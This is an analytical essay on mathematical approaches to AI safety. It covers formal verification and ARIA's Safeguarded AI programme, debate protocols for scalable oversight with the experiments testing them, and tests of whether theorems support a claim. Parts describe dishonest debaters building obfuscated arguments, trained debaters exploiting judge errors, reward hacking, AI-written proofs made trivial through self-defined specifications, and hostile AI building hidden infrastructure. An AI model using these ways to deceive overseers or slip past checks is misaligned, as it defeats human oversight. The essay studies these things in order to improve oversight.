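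If a verifier halves the range of every input once, a network with 5 inputs produces 32 cases and one with 50 produces about 10^15. Better methods avoid many of these splits, but network size remains the main obstacle. Researchers have proved properties of this kind for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that take a few numbers, such as distance and speed, and advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One such property is that if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a sharp right turn. The proof shows what the network advises, but whether the aircraft then miss each other also depends on the sensors, the pilots and the air.

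For networks that control physical systems, Ammann favours certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose a network runs a heater, and d is how many degrees the room is from its target. If each step at least halves the size of d, a room that starts 8 degrees off is within 1 degree after three steps. The certificate here is d², which falls to a quarter or less of its value at each step. A checker only has to confirm that a step always has this effect, without simulating every possible future. The check still relies on a model of the room, so the guarantee may fail if the model leaves out something like an open window.

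Language models are much larger. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 billion parameters, and many models have more. If a prompt consists of 1,000 word fragments, each from a list of 50,000, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts. Numbers this large don't rule out a proof, as the drug pump showed, but whoever writes the proof has to know why the program works, and nobody understands a large language model that well. A proof would also need a formal definition of "harmless", and none exists.

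### Defining harm

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson makes the missing definition of harm one of his main points. His example is a machine that prints DNA. He argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects inside a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single minimal cell, and a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and suggests that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

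A reader of Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposal was to answer narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". An engineer could prove that a machine never prints a sequence on a fixed list, because the proof only requires comparing strings of letters. But they also describe an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below some limit. Of these two proposals, Dickson's objection applies only to the second.

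The two specifications also offer very different protection. A customer could change a few letters of a listed sequence without changing the protein it encodes, or order it in two halves and join them later, and the machine would still comply with its specification. A developer can widen the list to cover these cases, but each addition comes from what biologists know, which the proof does not extend.

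Software has the same problem in a milder form. A critic in the discussion of Dickson's essay pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended, and even that it resists attack. Proving that the program will never harm anything else is much harder. An ordinary series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, and to rule this out, the proof would need a description of every such server.

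Omohundro replied that he focuses on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, for example by proving that a system can't leak its cryptographic keys, a property people know how to specify. His answer to undecidability arguments is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, as the drug pump illustrates. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports proving that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in every case. Omohundro's answer also works against this result.

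Omohundro's narrower aim still leaves a gap. Another participant said that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge issue. His long-term solution requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, which is a political problem that a proof cannot solve.

### Modelling the physical world and people

Dickson's most general objection is that a proof about symbols doesn't establish safety in the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that certain bugs were absent, but not that the rover would land. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

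Dickson says that advocates hope for guarantees of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe, now the science and technology lead of a British programme on the subject, correctly replied that this misrepresents the 2024 paper, whose specifications can allow a small probability of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro are closer to Dickson's description, as they write of systems that never lie, never escape and never invent bioweapons.

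Omohundro also argued that it is possible to model the world exactly, because known physics already accounts for everything in ordinary experience. If he is right about the physics, that answers Ben Goertzel's earlier worry, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. A critic replied that knowing the fundamental equations does not mean being able to use them. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure, and engineers rely on measurements and approximations specific to each material. A participant who agreed with Omohundro about the physics said that the critic was probably right about formal verification.

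People are harder to model than water, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This works well in some cases. Suppose a household robot takes half a second to stop and rolls 12 centimetres while braking, and people in the house move at no more than 2 metres per second. A person can cover at most 1 metre in half a second, so a robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.12 metres will stop before they touch. The argument depends on the limit on people's speed, reliable brakes and a sensor that detects everyone, but it doesn't require a model of human psychology.

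People's possible reactions to a conversation have no fixed limit. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, a critic asked how anyone would list the possible reactions to an AI that is good at exploiting human psychology. If the list includes every reaction, the verifier will reject every message, because any message might lead someone to do something terrible. If the list leaves some out, the guarantee depends on a theory of which reactions are impossible. The question has no good answer yet, and it concerns the kind of AI that worries people most.

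Even a perfect model needs initial conditions. To show how hard these are to measure, Dickson cites a multi-year project in which Google scientists mapped one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He says that Dalrymple and colleagues raise the problem only in a footnote and propose no solution. The footnote does propose inferring the conditions from observations and making cautious allowances for what remains unknown, but it gives no method. Dickson's objection is still weaker than it looks, because a cautious rule, like the one in the robot's safety argument, may need only a few measurements.

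### How model errors weaken a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues have a direct reply to the charge that every world model is wrong, which is to include the chance of error in the guarantee. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then

P(the specification holds in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)^n

| Chance of a model error per step | Guarantee over 100 steps | Guarantee over 10,000 steps |
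|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

The formula is sound, but its result depends on ε, which the proof can't provide. Someone who wants to be 95% confident that errors occur less than once in a million steps needs to observe about 3 million steps without an error, in conditions like those the system will face. Dalrymple and colleagues criticize empirical testing for depending on this similarity between test conditions and real use. Their approach moves the testing from the AI to the model. That can still be progress, because engineers can reuse one well-tested model of a power grid for many AI systems.

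Capable AI systems create a further problem, because the plans they choose determine which parts of the model matter. Suppose a model wrongly approves one plan in a million. An AI that searches 10 million plans for the most profitable one will find about ten wrongly approved plans, and they may look profitable because the model leaves out the damage they do. The average error rate is then a poor guide to whether the plan the AI picks is safe. To be useful, ε has to be a limit that holds even for the worst plan an AI could find.

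Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, an accurate enough world model must be possible. The inference is weak because a safety guarantee requires a model good enough for every plan the AI might try, while an attacker needs one good enough for a single plan that works and can correct it along the way. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

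Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI also recommend monitoring a system while it runs, with a backup controller ready to take over. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring is how an operator finds out that it isn't. A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* said that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", which leaves out the condition.

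### The change of direction at ARIA

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build support for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

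In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's plan to train specialized AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for writing and checking formal models. It later cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

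According to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aim is to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice offers further teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, with applications due by 31 October 2026.

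The programme has therefore moved towards the work that its critics thought feasible. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and has not conceded the critics' arguments. It still hopes to extend the tools to power grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Hatfield-Dodds said he was broadly in favour of using AI to build verified software, though he didn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. An operating system proven to have no security holes is protected against both hostile AI and hostile people, but the proof doesn't show that any AI has good aims.

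### When AI systems write the proofs

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work of producing a provably safe program into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They considered the last two the hard ones. As evidence that AI would soon help, they cited a rise in the share of one library's theorems that AI systems could prove, from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022.

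AI systems have since gone far beyond re-proving known theorems. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October 2026 it released 722 mathematical manuscripts that the model had written. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing *Scientific American*, that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

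The release also shows why checking matters. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The rest depend on human readers, who can't check hundreds of manuscripts at once.

If a model can write long proofs about fluids and prime numbers, the fourth step should get easier, because proofs about software should also take less work. However, software proofs are often long and tedious in ways that a mathematician's are not. Dalrymple also expects proofs to help with training. A model rewarded for passing tests can write code that handles only those tests, but a proof has to cover every case, so it is harder to cheat.

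An AI's proof of safety is hard to fake only if someone else writes the specification. Suppose a developer asks an AI to prove that a DNA synthesizer never prints a dangerous sequence, and lets it define "dangerous". If no sequence meets the definition, the theorem is trivially true, and the checker accepts a one-line proof. A subtler mistake, such as a definition that covers only sequences above a certain length, would be easy to miss among thousands of lines. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit those carefully.

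Mathematicians face a small version of the same problem. OpenAI says that its agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids that carries a million-dollar prize, in about 88 hours, and that writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the institute offering the prize called the problem "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needed review. Even if Lean has confirmed every step, a reviewer has to check that the Lean statement matches the institute's official wording of the problem. A deployed AI system has no such wording, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the machine itself, including its compiler, its chips and whatever its users connect to it. Ammann makes a related point that organizations need good reason to trust that a proof concerns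 the system in front of them.

AI also makes it easier to write papers whose mathematics doesn't support their claims. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the mathematician Peter Woit quotes the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim on a published paper based on work by GPT-5. Oppenheim considered the paper nonsense and predicted that more like it would pass peer review because their formalism looks sophisticated. A proof checker would catch bad algebra in such papers, but it wouldn't catch a correct theorem that doesn't address the paper's claim.

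### What "provable" leaves out

Authors differ in how clearly they say what a proof assumes.

| Claim | What it depends on | Where the assumption appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro: compliant hardware can't violate its contract | The hardware behaves like its formal model, even under attack | Not stated with the claim |
| Dalrymple and colleagues: a system satisfies its safety specification | The world model includes every relevant effect | In the definition of guaranteed safe AI |
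| Ammann: every theorem in the planned database is true | The checker and its axioms are sound | In the same sentence as the claim |
| Nayebi: agents are provably corrigible | Errors stay below a limit in every situation | In the theorems, but not in the abstract |

Tegmark and Omohundro write that breaking such a contract would be "provably physically impossible". A proof can establish that something is impossible in a model of a chip, but engineers have to take measurements to find out whether the same is true of the chip itself. Attackers have already found physical weaknesses that verified designs didn't include. The phrase hides this difference and is a clear case of mathiness, though the paper's practical proposals are often sensible.

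The claim that proof is the *only* path to control is itself unproven. Tegmark and Omohundro support it by arguing that if no proof of safety exists, hostile AIs will very likely find a weakness. That concern is reasonable for software that faces skilled attackers, but a system can be safe even if no one can prove it. A proof also doesn't prevent failures caused by something its model left out. To assess a claim that a product is provably safe, a buyer needs the exact statement that the checker confirmed and evidence that the product meets the proof's assumptions.

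## Debate and the complexity-theory analogy

Much of what people want from an AI system, such as good advice, has no formal specification to check answers against, so someone has to judge them. Judging them gets harder when the system is more capable than the judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training treats the debate as a zero-sum game. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter.

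In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears the whole case for either place. But if both sides always make their strongest reply, the outcome of this one line of argument is evidence about all the others they could have pursued.

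### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues compare forms of supervision with a hierarchy of such classes.

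| What the judge does | Class of problems |
|---|---|
| Answers the question alone | P |
| Checks an answer | NP |
| Checks an answer and one rebuttal | Σ₂P |
| Judges a debate whose length can grow with the question | PSPACE |

Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P, though nobody has proved it. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

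One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half to dispute. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
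| 15 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's counts for the two halves must add up to her previous count, so if that count was wrong, at least one of the new ones is wrong too. The judge checks the sums and then whether 15 is prime. A range of 2^100 numbers is too large for anyone to count one by one, but a debate about it needs only 100 halvings.

Applying this to real systems takes three assumptions:

- The debaters play optimally, however much computation that requires. Bob has to know which half contains the error.
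- The judge is reliable on small steps, such as testing 15.
- Honesty is no harder than dishonesty. The theorem gets this for free, because its debaters have unlimited computing power. For debaters with limited power, it is a separate assumption.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a neural network that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. They then had two programs take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time otherwise. Neither program could misreport a pixel, and both searched for good moves with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore built in something close to optimal play and couldn't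 show whether training would produce it.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of debate in which human debaters and judges worked on physics questions. Dishonest debaters evaded questions and exploited ambiguous words, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. After all these changes, a dishonest debater could still often build a long, flawed argument without either debater knowing where the flaw was. The researchers called these obfuscated arguments.

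Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. To deny that it has any factors, a dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, that no factor is below X and that none is above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

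They also give a recipe in which the debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so even a truthful account of the debater's beliefs wouldn't reveal where the flaw is.

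Irving and others had warned years earlier that optimal play might take too much computation. The experiments showed that people could often create such cases in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which a judge can check a single written proof with the help of random choices. This is close to the second row of the ladder. Unlimited debaters were therefore a critical assumption, since replacing them with realistic ones removes most of the theorem's guarantee.

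### Theorems for limited debaters

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves a result in which the honest side has the higher expected payoff even when its computation is limited. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes one version, in which one debater goes through a computation step by step and states the probability of each possible next step. The other debater accepts or objects to each statement. The judge rules on the first objection, and if there is none, the first debater wins.

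This prevents obfuscation because the argument has no unexplored branches, but the debater has to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be too long for an AI to produce even when its own computation is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting claims but gave the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how probable each one is. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction of his error, she gains in proportion to its size. If she is wrong, she loses.

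Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, her average reward is

0.9 · (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 · (0 − 0.9) = 0

If she says it is too high, the average is also 0. In the original kind of debate, Bob had to find the false sub-claim, but here he only needs to be uncertain to the right degree.

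The theorem shows that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her sub-claims and her argument is "stable", a condition explained below. It also shows that a dishonest Alice does badly on average against some Bob who needs only "comparable" computation. However, the limit on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so "comparable" is accurate only if Alice makes very few at a time. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody could run, because it uses the true answers. It therefore establishes that a good Bob exists, but training might not find him.

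### How much a conclusion depends on each part

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

Suppose 66 out of 99 studies show that a drug works, and the conclusion is whatever most studies show. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be flawed to reverse it. If 17 of them, chosen at random, are flawed, each of the 66 has a 26% chance of being flawed, but the conclusion always changes. This is the worst case, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies showed that the drug works, one flawed study would be enough to reverse the conclusion, and ρ would be 50.

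An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the current co-authors found and corrected the error.

An honest Alice whose only arguments are unstable can lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because their protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable.

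*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice states a definite answer to each sub-claim. Bob wins at once if he can show that ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that one. If Alice falsely says that 66 of the 99 studies are favourable, she must have misreported at least 17 of those, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a misreported study, even if he doesn't know which they are.

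A debate of d rounds catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows how many debates it could take on average to catch a false claim if every sub-claim splits the same way for three rounds.

| Alice's argument | ρ | Debates needed to catch a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies are favourable | 3.9 | about 59 |
| 50 of 99 studies are favourable | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 99 | 970,299 |

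The guarantee covers each individual question, whereas the 2025 result holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer questions to the judge if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not inspect. Stability is therefore a critical assumption for every debate of this type, whatever its rules, unless someone finds a way to use more than the judge's answers.

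Some new work still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can settle, the amount of the transcript the judge needs to look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Obfuscated arguments are as much a problem for this result as for the original debate result.

### Trials with language models

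The best-known early trials date from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read, and found that the debates helped weaker judges. Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. The benefits on these tasks were smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

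Both teams also compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the researchers made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in one such comparison, judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. This kind of consultancy is a weak baseline, because a model that chose its own answer would probably be right more often.

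Irving and colleagues suggested hiding information from the judge as a stand-in for debaters who think better than the judge. The weaker results with visible passages suggest that debate helps mainly by supplying quotations. If so, such experiments provide little evidence about whether debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't do the reasoning.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore showed judges everything. A stronger model proposed a solution to one of 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares this setup with a consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its own solution. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

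| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero, and a simpler prompt cut the third gain to 7.3 points. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge independently checked the criticisms. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can't establish this as a rule.

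Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A debate with one solution and one critique corresponds to the third row of the ladder. The theorem's power comes from longer exchanges that narrow a dispute. The gains are real, but they are stronger evidence that a second opinion helps than that the theorem's mechanism works.

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In the main experiment, people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's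 votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are improvements, but a single judge was still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results with language models as judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Prompted models are a poor substitute for optimal debaters, so experiments that train the debaters are closer to the theory. Carro and colleagues cite two such experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which violates the second assumption, that the judge is reliable. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback.

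No theorem predicts any of these percentages. The 2018 result predicts that honesty wins under optimal play with a flawless judge, and that longer debates can settle harder questions. It does not address how much an imperfect judge gains from debate, whether training approaches optimal play, or which subjects suit debate. The later theorems do address the last question, and imply that debate should work better when many pieces of evidence support a conclusion than when every step in a long argument has to hold.

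### Whether the theory is more than an analogy

Sceptics say the complexity classes are only an analogy, because a person is not a polynomial-time algorithm and most questions people care about have no formal statement. Irving and colleagues agree, calling the complexity arguments "analogies only", and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They reply that the analogy still shows that, in theory, the judge's weakness need not limit what a supervised system can do. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also describes the link as a "promising analogy".

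I think this is a good answer to anyone who claims that a judge can never supervise work too complex to check directly, since one idealized counterexample is enough. But Irving and colleagues go further when they discuss biased judges, writing that the PSPACE argument indicates "there is some threshold of judge performance" above which only the debaters' abilities limit debate in practice. The theorem doesn't imply this, because it allows a different, flawless judge for each problem and contains no measure of how good a judge is. A person who tends to accept whatever fits their existing beliefs may not be above any such threshold.

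The scope of the newer theorems depends largely on whether real arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list training language models with their protocol as an open problem, and no published experiment appears to have tested the stability assumption on trained models. The closest evidence is discouraging, since Barnes and Christiano found that even honest arguments about their physics questions could be long, with many steps where one error might undermine the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving such arguments to a proof checker where possible and keeping debate for empirical questions, but a physics argument that is too fragile for debate may also be hard to check formally if it is written in ordinary language.

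Researchers could test stability without training debaters. They could ask a model to break down several hundred questions with known answers, from fields such as medicine, law and software, and calculate ρ for the best argument it finds for each. If ρ is usually around 4, the theorems cover much of what people want to supervise. If ρ is usually close to the number of sub-claims, catching a lie would take about as much work as checking the entire argument.

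## How to tell whether mathematics supports a paper's claim

Most theorems about AI alignment depend on some idealized condition. The newer debate theorems, for example, depend on stable arguments. Rejecting every theorem with a false assumption would mean rejecting nearly all of them, along with much of physics, so it is more useful to ask how a false assumption affects the conclusion.

### Why scientists assume things that are false

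According to a standard formula, the time a pendulum takes to swing out and back depends only on its length L and the strength of gravity g:

T = 2π√(L/g)

The simple pendulum formula assumes tiny swings, no air and a weightless string. All three assumptions are false, but physicists know how to correct for each. For wider swings, the first correction multiplies the period T by 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle in radians. A swing out to 20 degrees takes about 0.8% longer than the simple formula predicts, and a swing out to 60 degrees about 7% longer. In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin called this Galilean idealization. A modeller can put the missing details back step by step, and if the predictions improve each time, that is evidence that the simple model was roughly right.

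Turner's defence of optimal policies as a simplified model relied on the hope that the model could later be corrected, as the θ²/16 term corrects the small-angle formula for a pendulum's period. But nobody has a similar correction for a neural network that training has left some distance from optimal.

Some models are not meant to be corrected in this way. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) also describes minimalist idealization, in which a modeller keeps only the factors that make the main difference. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) treats an AI agent that helps optimize an algorithm as a robot that helps pick apples. This turns the common remark that such agents only pick low-hanging fruit into a question about which apples the robot can reach. If the robot can reach 60 of the 100 apples on a tree and picks them all, a second robot of the same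 height can't pick any more. Adding leaves to the model wouldn't help isolate this effect.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, distinguishes several things a modeller may mean by a false assumption:

- The missing factor is too small to matter. A safety proof for a computer program might assume Newtonian physics, for example.
- The result applies only where the assumption holds, as with a proof that covers sensor readings within a certain range.
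- The assumption makes the mathematics solvable.
- The assumption is a first step that later work will replace. The unlimited debaters of 2018 turned out to be an example.

The third reason is the weakest, because it concerns the modeller's convenience and gives no reason to expect the conclusion to hold in the world.

### The dispute over theorems in alignment

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, and Rohin Shah disagreed about this in an online discussion. Shah wrote that for properties of a complex real environment, the options are often "don't prove things" or "prove things with unrealistic assumptions that don't hold". His example was a bridge whose designer has never thought of resonance, the large movement that builds up when a force pushes at the bridge's natural frequency. The designer might assume too low a limit on the forces and prove the bridge safe.

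Kosoy replied that even the simplest model of a vibrating object includes resonance, whether or not the designer has thought of it. If r is the frequency of the force divided by the natural frequency, and r is less than 1, then without friction

movement under a rhythmic force / movement under a steady force = 1/(1 − r²)

The ratio is 1.3 when r is 0.5, about 5 when r is 0.9 and about 50 when r is 0.99. A proof that limits both the strength and the frequency of the forces therefore covers resonance automatically, if the limits are realistic.

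The bridge example supports both points. The theory identifies frequency as something to measure, which a designer might otherwise miss. But if the designer assumed a steady load, the proof could be correct and the bridge could still collapse when the load varies.

Shah said he objected only to theoretical guarantees of safety, not to theory in general, and that people extrapolate well without theorems when they write code. Kosoy answered that trial and error would risk too great a loss with a spaceship to Mars or a superintelligent AI. Much of their disagreement depends on how many chances developers will get. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, developers can learn from a series of small failures and need proofs less.

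A guarantee also can't be stronger than its premise. If a theorem shows that a system is safe whenever X is true, then

P(safe) ≥ P(X)

Suppose a theorem shows that a system is safe if X is true. If tests have already made a developer 90% confident that the system is safe, and the developer is only 60% confident of X, the theorem adds little. But X doesn't have to be proved for the theorem to be useful. Someone might reasonably run an AI that is safe if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, since mathematicians are almost certain that this is true.

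The economist Dani Rodrik's rule partly resolves the dispute: he accepts unrealistic assumptions unless they are critical. He advises critics to ask how the results would change if a doubtful assumption were more realistic. By this rule, Shah's second option is harmless when the false assumption isn't critical. Shah's objection still has force when nobody can tell which assumptions are critical, as often happens with models of human behaviour. The five tests below are ways to find out which assumptions are critical and whether a theorem bears on a paper's claim at all.

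### Delete the mathematics

A reader can check whether the mathematics supports a paper's claims about AI systems by writing each claim in a plain sentence and asking whether there would be less reason to believe it without the equations and theorems.

In a 1906 letter, the economist Alfred Marshall advised using mathematics as shorthand, translating the result into English, illustrating it with examples that matter in real life, and then burning the mathematics. When he couldn't find such examples, he burned the English too, which he said he did often.

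*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has an equation that is easy to delete. It is numbered 64 and reads, in full:

better AI → more productive AI research → better AI

The sentence before it describes the same loop in words, so removing it would lose nothing. It is decorative by the definition used here, but harmless, because the paper points out that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

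Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the same loop with mathematics that is harder to remove. They write A for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and C is the capability of the resulting AI systems. An elasticity ε is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed, the growth rate of A rises as A grows only if

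ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The product measures how much research benefits from better AI systems. Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% rise in capability speeds up improvements by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so growth slows down. If AI systems were twice as helpful to research, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

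In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The condition shows that this is too strong, because even if AI systems do all the research, growth can slow as new ideas become harder to find. Without the mathematics, a reader would know that there is a feedback loop but not how strong it has to be to produce an explosion.

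### Replace the suggestive name

A reader can test a paper's main claim by replacing each important term with a letter, keeping the term's definition, and rereading the claim. If the claim now needs an argument that it didn't seem to need before, it had seemed justified because of the term's name rather than its definition.

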